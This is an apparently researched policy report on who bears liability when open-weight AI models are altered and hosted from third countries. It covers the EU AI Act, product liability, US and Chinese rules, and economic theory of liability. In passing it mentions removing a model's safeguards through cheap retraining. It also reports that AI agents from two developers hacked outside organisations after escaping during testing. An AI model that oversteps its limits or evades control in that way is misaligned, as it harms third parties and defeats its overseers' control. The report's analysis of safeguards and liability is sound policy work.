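# Who answers for safety when open-weight AI models are served from third countries

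## How an open-weight model reaches its users and who is involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run the model. Some companies, called hosts, load a model that someone else trained onto their own or rented computers and sell access to it over the internet. A host can set up in a third country, one that is home to neither the developer nor the customers. If the model helps to cause serious harm, the injured people face several firms and individuals in different jurisdictions, each of whom did only part of the work. It is uncertain whether a court or regulator could make any of them take precautions beforehand or pay compensation afterwards.

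### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a fairly short program, which sets out a fixed sequence of calculations, and the weights, which are the values used in those calculations. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the output is good, which takes a very large amount of computing. The result is a set of ordinary files, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost.

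An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and code, which many developers withhold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing material hardly matters for questions of responsibility, because the weights and freely available software are enough to run a model and retrain it.

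A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, so it handles every request. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, says such a developer can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights permanently ends these controls for the released version. Özcan and colleagues also write that release cannot be undone. A file deleted from one website remains on every computer that has downloaded it, and the owner of any of those computers can post it again.

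A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to switch the model off for every user. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, it could have shut down only its own service.

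The licence still ties an open-weight model to its developer after release. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, mentions licence terms on acceptable use, volume of use, branding and the training of competing models. But the developer can bring a claim under the licence only against somebody it can find, and Özcan and colleagues consider such terms to be often hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

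A developer that wants to influence what others do with its model therefore has to act before release. Moonshot did so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Maier reports that the company measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this partly by cutting hacking data.

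The permanence of a release also attracts users. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model once a customer has it, that customers need not send their data back to the provider, and that some kinds of safety research are possible only with access to the weights. If someone could design a rule that made releases revocable, it would take away part of what users want from them.

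### The route of the weights and the route of a request

In April 2024 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, held a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub to map who does what with open models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the field into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. Its hosting category includes both sites that only store models and sites that also run them. This section treats the two separately because they have access to different information. The weights and the user's request travel by separate routes and meet at the host that runs the model.

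The developer creates the weights. It picks the training data, tests the model, trains it to decline harmful requests and writes the licence. After release, the developer doesn't know how others use the model unless someone tells it. It can publish a safer version, but nobody is obliged to adopt it.

The developer uploads the model's files to a repository. The best known is Hugging Face, where Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. A repository's operator knows who uploaded a file and has at least an account or network address for those who download it. The operator can attach conditions to a download or remove a model, but cannot see or control what happens to copies that have already been downloaded.

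A modifier may then train the model further on new data. Most modifiers want a model that is better at a task such as legal drafting or at a particular language, but others want one that no longer refuses requests. Özcan and colleagues describe this sort of retraining as cheap and easy. They also warn that well-meaning modifiers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss this. The modifier decides whether to pass the altered version on. If it does, it gives up control of that version, as the developer did with the original.

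The host then loads the weights, original or altered, onto its machines and waits for customers.

Suppose a user types a question into a travel agency's chat window. The agency is the deployer, since it has built the model into its own product. It sees the question and the answer, usually knows the customer, and can filter what goes in or close an account. It may send the question straight to a host or use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts, perhaps the cheapest or fastest at that moment. The router's operator sees the text and can remove a host from its list. When a router is used, the user may not know which company produced the answer or in which country, and the host may know only the router's operator as its customer.

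The host runs the model on the user's text, so it can read that text. It can also keep records, screen requests and answers, turn customers away, swap in another model or switch the service off. Partnership on AI notes that services that run models for users may have much the same controls as application developers, including monitoring of use. Once the weights are published, the host therefore has many of the powers that the developer of a closed model would have had, though it may have had no part in making the model and may know little about it. A host could be two people with rented computers, but some are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

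Unless the host has its own machines, it rents them from a data centre owner. The owner knows who the host is, how much it is billed, how much electricity the machines use and how much traffic they carry. It does not normally read requests, and it has no say in how the model answers. It can end the contract and shut off the machines, but this stops the host's harmless business as well as the harmful part.

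No single party can do everything that a closed developer can, but most can take some safety measures. Partnership on AI gives the example of sexual images made of real people without their consent. The developer can screen its training data, the developer and the modifier can build in filters, the hosting service can enforce rules on models made to produce such images, and the application developer can add detection and a way for users to complain. The organisation also warns that with so many parties involved, responsibility can fall "through the cracks".

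### Three ways to run the same model

People discussing open-weight models often conflate three arrangements that differ in who operates the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro moved from the first arrangement to the other two within about two weeks.

When Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it was available only through the developer's own service, meaning Moonshot's apps and programming interface. During that period, Moonshot could monitor, limit and withdraw the model like the developer of any closed model, and someone with a complaint had one known company to complain about. That company may well be foreign to the user, but this brings only the familiar difficulties of dealing with any foreign supplier.

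The weights came out on November 4, and from then on any company anywhere could host the model. This report is mainly about the second arrangement, in which someone other than the developer and the user runs the model for money, from a place where those two may have no presence.

The third possibility is that users run a copy on their own machines. Cooley's lawyers note that a business doing this becomes responsible for controlling access, monitoring use and guarding against bad output, and that it may have no promise from a provider to cover its losses. If a criminal runs the copy, no outside party sees the requests. The operator and the user are the same, so it is simple to say who is responsible, although catching that person may be very hard. A firm that rents bare machines abroad and runs the model on them for its own use also belongs here, because there is no separate host.

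Model size limits the third arrangement. Some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but the strongest are far too large. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, close to ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who want to use a model of that class have to go through a host or the developer, so regulators have a company to look for, at least for the largest models.

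### Why the question matters in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An injured person in Europe or America who wanted to pursue a claim against the developer would therefore often face a company in China. The models are also capable enough to cause serious harm.

How good open-weight models are depends on the measure. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind public closed models, counting from the day one of them first reached its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

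The lag behind closed models is longer for attacks on computer systems. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) did about as well as a closed model from February. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a many-step attack by itself, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In the autumn, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using a different index.

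Measuring the lag in months can make open-weight and closed models look closer than they are. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models from April 2026, and it declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them on the same schedule. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together in July, the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Less capable models can still do damage. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about 1,000 dollars each. If the lag holds, an ability that developers of closed models now restrict through identity checks and monitoring will be for sale from hosts in any country about half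 a year later.

According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The article also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Such an order would bind hosts in the United States, but competitors elsewhere could keep serving Chinese models to American customers unless another rule covered them.

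### The example used throughout

The same invented case will serve for every law and remedy considered below.

| Country | Who is there | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | Trained the model and published its weights |
| B | A small company, registered there, that is both modifier and host | Altered the model and sold access to it online |
| C | The data-centre owner | Rented machines to the company from B |
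| E | The user and the people harmed | Used the service; the losses come to 10 million euros |

B and C are both third countries. The harm may be a break-in that the model helped a criminal carry out, or a bad answer that a business relied on. We assume the company in B owns little besides its rental contract and a modest bank balance, so even a complete win in court against it would recover very little.

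The developer in A can point out that it had lost control of the model before anyone altered it, and the data-centre owner in C that it never saw a request. The user may be untraceable, or as poor as the host. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability even without a foreign host, especially for developers. Yet the developer and the data-centre owner may both be substantial companies with known addresses, and the owner could end the service within hours.

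This chain may spread liability so thinly that nobody answers for the 10 million euros. Answering for harm can mean obeying an order to prevent it or paying for it afterwards, and different parties may have these duties. The owner in C is well placed to obey an order to stop, though it may owe the victims nothing. The developer in A can no longer stop anything, but it may be rich enough to pay.

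## What current law says about who is responsible

Most laws that now apply to AI models place their duties on the company that trained the model. A company that alters a model and sells access to it rarely takes on those duties, and a company that hosts a model unchanged has almost none. In the example, the developer in country A is therefore the main target of regulation, although it can no longer switch the model off.

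Under a safety law such as the EU's AI Act, a regulator can order a company to test a model or reduce its risks, and can fine it if it refuses. The fine goes to public funds. Injured people get compensation separately, through liability law, so a regulator could win its case while the people in country E receive nothing.

### Foreign developers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks well, have applied since August 2, 2025. They bind the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

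The EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the developer that uploaded it, not the repository's operator. A Chinese developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face can therefore be a provider under EU law without an office or a paying customer in Europe. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and it intends to follow the guidelines.

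Providers must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which are classed as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A developer that has published its weights must still report these incidents, although it may learn of one at a foreign host only from the news.

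The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training data. By that estimate, a model with 80 billion active parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would be almost exactly at the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act has no cut-off at 70 billion parameters, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives that figure as the dividing line.

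Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the two kinds of documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify for this exemption, providers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, though it accepts proportionate safety restrictions. Providers may also sell optional services alongside the free weights. Moonshot could not have claimed the exemption for Kimi K3.1 Pro before November 4, because it had not yet published the weights.

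The Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the developers of the strongest open-weight models have the same duties as their closed competitors. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, considers the Act's exemptions for open-source AI very limited. They matter more for foreign developers of smaller models, who can supply Europe without having anyone there for the regulator to contact.

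Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires other foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before the model goes on the market. The representative deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider. According to the text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office can therefore lose its local contact when a breach is suspected.

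### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. The European Commission decided that this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's indicator, a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

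Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens. If the company in B retrained the model on 10 million tokens to stop it from refusing requests, it would use one 500,000th of that amount.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP.

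The Commission chose this measure because it is fairly easy to estimate and treats large and small models alike. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The test works reasonably well when a company adds new abilities through heavy retraining, but badly when someone removes safeguards, which can make a model much more dangerous with very little computing.

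Because the one-third figure is only "indicative", the Commission could argue that the company in B significantly changed the model's systemic risk and is therefore its provider, however much computing it used. The company would reply that it had relied on the only number the Commission published. No court has yet decided between these readings.

A modifier that passes the test needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

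In the guidelines, the Commission also reasons that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should consider smaller modifications before release, including attempts to remove the safeguards, but the guidelines don't state such a duty explicitly. Whether developers should also pay for the resulting harm is a separate question.

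A developer may be able to avoid EU duties by keeping its model out of the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to a company that builds it into a product sold in the EU remains the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider of the model.

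A developer that uses this kind of exclusion would presumably lose the open-source exemption, because the licence would no longer let everyone use the model. But a developer that isn't a provider doesn't need the exemption. The guidelines don't explain whether a sentence in the licence is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the weights. If it is, the full duties could pass from a large developer in A to a small company in B.

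### Whether a host that changes nothing has any duty

A host that runs someone else's model unchanged usually has no duties as a model provider, because it neither developed nor commissioned the model. If the developer has already posted the weights for download in the EU, the host's later offer isn't the first supply there either. The European Commission's examples of providers include a developer that uploads a model to a repository and a consortium that commissions one, but none is a host running an unchanged model.

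The Act also places duties on importers, distributors and deployers, but these concern AI systems, which are models with further components such as a user interface. A host that offers a chatbot under its own name therefore supplies a system and can be that system's provider. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the rules for systems reach providers outside the EU if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output.

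Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, although systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. From December 2, the Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit material of people without their consent. The ban could apply to a host that has never altered the model it runs. None of these rules requires a host to test whether the model helps people break into computers.

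A host that sells only a programming interface probably does not have even these duties, because its customer supplies the finished system. The host's duties therefore depend on whether it offers its own chat window, although it can read and block requests either way. Data-protection law may still govern how the host handles users' text, but it protects users' privacy rather than the people they harm.

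Enforcement is also weaker for hosts. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and the underlying model. When a host's chatbot runs another company's model, supervision falls mostly to national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2, 2025.

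### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures and have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

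The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's company represents model providers, so it saw the process from their side.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

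The question about monitoring suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer that has published its weights can answer it only for its own service.

In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Moonshot could obey a recall of Kimi K3.1 Pro by closing its own service and deleting its repository page, but other hosts could keep running their copies. The order would not bind a host in B that isn't a provider.

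The best-known cases concern closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Lawyers said the Act's exemption for research was an obstacle in these cases because the agents had escaped during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reported doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend.

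The AI Office is still building up its staff and rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office's procedural rules were still a draft in October. Under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would help in slow cases against foreign companies. The steps reported so far are requests for information to developers, and none concerns a company that only hosts someone else's model.

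### Compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out five weeks too early to be covered by the new rules, so claims about the original release fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. But if the company in B substantially alters the model and first sells its version in 2027, that version can count as a new product under the new rules.

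The new directive covers only some of the losses in the example. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim at all. If a business loses 10 million euros because it relied on a bad answer, or because a criminal used the model to break into its network, it has to claim under contracts or under national law, where it will usually have to prove fault.

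For losses that the directive does cover, the injured person can look for a defendant in this order:

1. The manufacturer is liable wherever it is. If a defective component caused the damage, its manufacturer can be liable too.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable as well.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, a fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a company that handles at least two of the storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch of a product.
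4. If the injured person cannot identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same can apply to an online marketplace that appears to be the seller.

Member states may also use compensation funds for victims who get nothing because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. They don't have to create such funds.

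This order was designed for physical goods shipped into the EU. An importer is whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. If a user in E opens an account with the host in B, the host is selling directly from abroad and the user is only a customer, so there may be no importer. A data-centre owner that rents out machines doesn't pack or dispatch anything. A European company that resells access might count as an importer or distributor. A company that builds the model into software it sells is the manufacturer of that software and can be liable if the model is defective.

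An authorised representative appointed to comply with the AI Act could also give injured people a defendant in the EU. The directive covers a person in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks, and a representative under the Act may fit this description. But the Act doesn't require a representative for providers of smaller open-source models or for hosts that aren't providers.

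The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This clearly exempts a volunteer who posts a small model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its weights and sells access to the same model. The directive's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software. A developer could argue that a free download involves neither, and an injured person could answer that the release advertises a paid service. If the exemption applies and another company builds the model into a commercial product, that company, not the developer, is liable for a defect in the model.

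The company in B is the more natural defendant, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want this rule to match the AI Act, so that whoever becomes the new provider also becomes the new manufacturer. Their test would consider both how much computing the change took and whether it creates or increases risks, so removing safeguards could count as substantial even if it took little computing. The Commission's one-third test would not prevent this, because its guidelines expressly don't apply to liability law.

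Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping the base version of a model, so that testers can trace a harmful output to the original or to later changes. Open weights make this easier because an expert for the injured people could download A's version and give it the same request. If it refuses and B's version complies, the alteration is the likely cause. But the expert would also need B's version, which B could delete.

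Victims who won a judgment against the company in B would still go largely unpaid. The developer can argue that its original model was not defective or that the free-software exemption protects it.

### American state laws and the federal review

The best-known American safety laws for advanced models also focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These companies must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

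California's SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models, and it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. But it imposes no duties on a company that only runs the model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't give people harmed by a model a right to compensation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to resemble the Californian law more closely. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like that law, it places no duties on foreign hosts. Both laws could give the public information about what a developer knew before release, which may help in an ordinary negligence claim.

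At federal level, the Trump administration's review of new frontier models is supposed to be voluntary. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. If so, the review leaves out the models that developers cannot withdraw later. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The United States has also used export controls on models and data-centre chips, but those controls govern who may obtain the technology and don't give victims anyone to sue.

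### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese law could reach the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and similar models more easily than a foreign court could. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft makes 23 additions for AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). For example, it would prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and restrict exports of certain AI chip designs.

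The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology. They would not cover foreigners' use of such models through a programming interface, website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt.

A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling access to a restricted model through its own service, but might need permission to install the same model in a data centre abroad. Once the weights are public, the catalogue would no longer prevent a foreign host from running the model.

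The first release is harder to classify. The commerce ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests developers might need a licence before publishing weights that contain restricted technology. If so, China could control which models reach foreign hosts, but only before release.

The catalogue was still a draft when the public consultation closed on November 15, but a requirement for exporters to register certain technology transfers had already taken effect on October 16. Even in final form, the rules would mainly protect China's security and technology. The ministry also wants to prevent misuse such as AI-generated malicious software, but the draft gives no legal claim to people harmed by an exported model.

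### The laws applied to the example

The table assumes that the developer in A published the weights commercially and that the company in B removed the safeguards with very little computing. Each law could apply in country E or country A.

| Law | Developer in A | Modifier and host in B | Data-centre owner in C | People harmed in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Has a provider's duties, including safety duties if the model has systemic risk | Probably has no model duties; has transparency duties if it offers a chatbot | Has no duties for the model | Can complain to the regulator but get no compensation |
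| EU Product Liability Directive | May be liable if the original was defective and the free-software exemption doesn't apply | Is liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial and made the model defective, but can pay little | Is probably not liable | Individuals can claim for certain losses; companies cannot |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Has reporting duties if it meets the size thresholds | Has no duties as a host | Has no duties | Get no compensation under these laws |
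| US federal review | Is reportedly exempt if it is American; otherwise can take part voluntarily | Has no duties | Has no duties | Get no compensation |
| China's draft export catalogue | If Chinese, may need a licence before release, but not once the technology is public | Can use public weights without a licence | Has no duties for public weights | Get no compensation |

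## What liability theory predicts when several countries are involved

The company in B can do more than anyone else to prevent harm from the altered model, but victims could recover very little from it. Economists who study accident law treat liability mainly as an incentive. They predict that a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will prevent that harm whenever prevention is cheaper. The incentive weakens if the company expects to pay for only part of the harm.

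### What care is worth to a host

Suppose the company in B could check its customers' identities and screen their requests. This would cost 60,000 euros a year and lower the yearly chance of the 10-million-euro harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, would fall from 200,000 euros to 50,000. This care would therefore prevent 150,000 euros of expected harm a year, two and a half times what it costs.

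A host that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take care, because doing so would cut its total expected cost from 200,000 euros to 110,000. The table compares this host with three that expect to pay less. Amounts are in euros per year, except for the assets.

| Host's situation | Expected payments without care | Expected payments with care | What care saves the host | When care pays for itself |
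|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | Already does |
| Has assets of only 500,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | Assets of 4 million |
| Victims abroad manage to collect 30% of the time | 60,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 | A success rate of 40% |
| Answers for only a quarter of the harm | 50,000 | 12,500 | 37,500 | A share of 40% |

Taking care costs 60,000 euros, and only the host that pays for all the harm would save more than that by doing so. The others would be better off financially if they took less care and accepted the higher risk.

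### A host with little to lose

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A host with 500,000 euros therefore loses no more by causing 10 million euros of harm than by causing 500,000.

Shavell's model leaves out that money spent on care reduces what victims could collect. This makes little difference here. If the 60,000 euros for care came out of the host's assets, the host would start taking care at assets of 3.98 million euros instead of 4 million.

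When companies have few assets, too many of them also enter risky businesses. A careless host with 500,000 euros in assets causes expected harm of 200,000 euros a year but expects to pay victims only 10,000, so it will open if it can earn 50,000. Even a careful host would cost society 110,000 euros a year in precautions and remaining harm, so a business that earns 50,000 shouldn't operate.

The incentive to take care also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives poor companies a stronger incentive, because taking care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, the host would start taking care under negligence once its assets reached 3 million euros.

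This advantage can disappear in practice. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless company can escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway. In the example, a quarter of the harms would have happened even with care. If the host could always prove which ones, it would again need 4 million euros before care paid for itself. Businesses harmed by a model in the EU will usually have to prove fault, so they may face this defence.

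### Judgments that stop at the border and liability split four ways

A rich host can also escape payment. Victims in E may be unable to find it, or a court in B may refuse to enforce a judgment from E. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem and show that its effects differ from those of low assets.

Low assets cap what a host pays, while a low chance that victims collect reduces every expected payment in proportion. If the harm were only 100,000 euros, a host with 500,000 could pay all of it, but a rich host from which victims collect 30% of the time would expect to pay 30,000. The difference also affects what kind of care a host takes. If closing suspicious accounts quickly would halve the harm from 10 million euros to 5 million, the host with 500,000 would save nothing by doing so, because it would lose everything either way, while the rich host would expect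 to save 1.5 million.

Courts could make up for a low success rate in lawsuits by awarding higher damages. If the host had 20 million euros, raising the award from 10 million to about 13.4 million would make it worthwhile for the host to take care. A larger award would not affect a host with 500,000 euros, because it already stands to lose everything it owns.

The law can weaken the incentive to take care even if everyone is rich and easy to sue. Suppose the developer, the company in B, the data-centre owner and the user are each liable for a quarter of the harm. Care by the company in B would still be worth 150,000 euros to society, but the company would save only 37,500 and the other three would save the rest.

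These problems can occur together. If the host has 500,000 euros and victims collect 30% of the time, taking care saves the host only 2,250 euros a year. Making it liable for the whole harm instead of a quarter would not change that saving, because a quarter of the harm is already five times what the host owns.

### Choosing the party that can prevent harm most cheaply

A court or legislature can also decide which party should be liable. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that it should be the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The host in the example would fail this test if it didn't spend 60,000 euros to prevent 150,000 euros of expected harm.

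Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed placing strict liability on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. The court would not have to make that comparison. For an open-weight model, this party will often be the host, because it can read requests and close accounts.

But the cheapest cost avoider has little reason to act if nobody can make it pay. Suppose the data-centre owner in C could reduce the risk by the same amount by vetting its tenants, at a cost of 90,000 euros. Making the owner liable would give society a net gain of 60,000 euros a year, compared with 90,000 if the host took care. If vetting cost 200,000 euros, the owner would compensate victims rather than prevent the break-ins.

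### What joint liability would repair

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full 10 million euros from any one liable party, while under several liability each party pays only its own share. A party that pays more than its share can often recover the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) found that negligence rules can lead to the right level of care, with or without contribution, if everyone has perfect information. Courts in E would have much less information about what a company in B did.

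Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, compared the two rules using two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If both firms can pay, joint liability under a negligence rule leads both to take proper care, because a firm that is careless while the other is careful has to pay for all the additional damage. By the same logic, if only the host were careless, it could not pass three quarters of the damages to the others, so care would again be worth its cost.

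Under strict liability, by contrast, joint liability doesn't improve care as long as everyone can pay, because contribution claims leave each party bearing only its own share. The host would still save only 37,500 euros.

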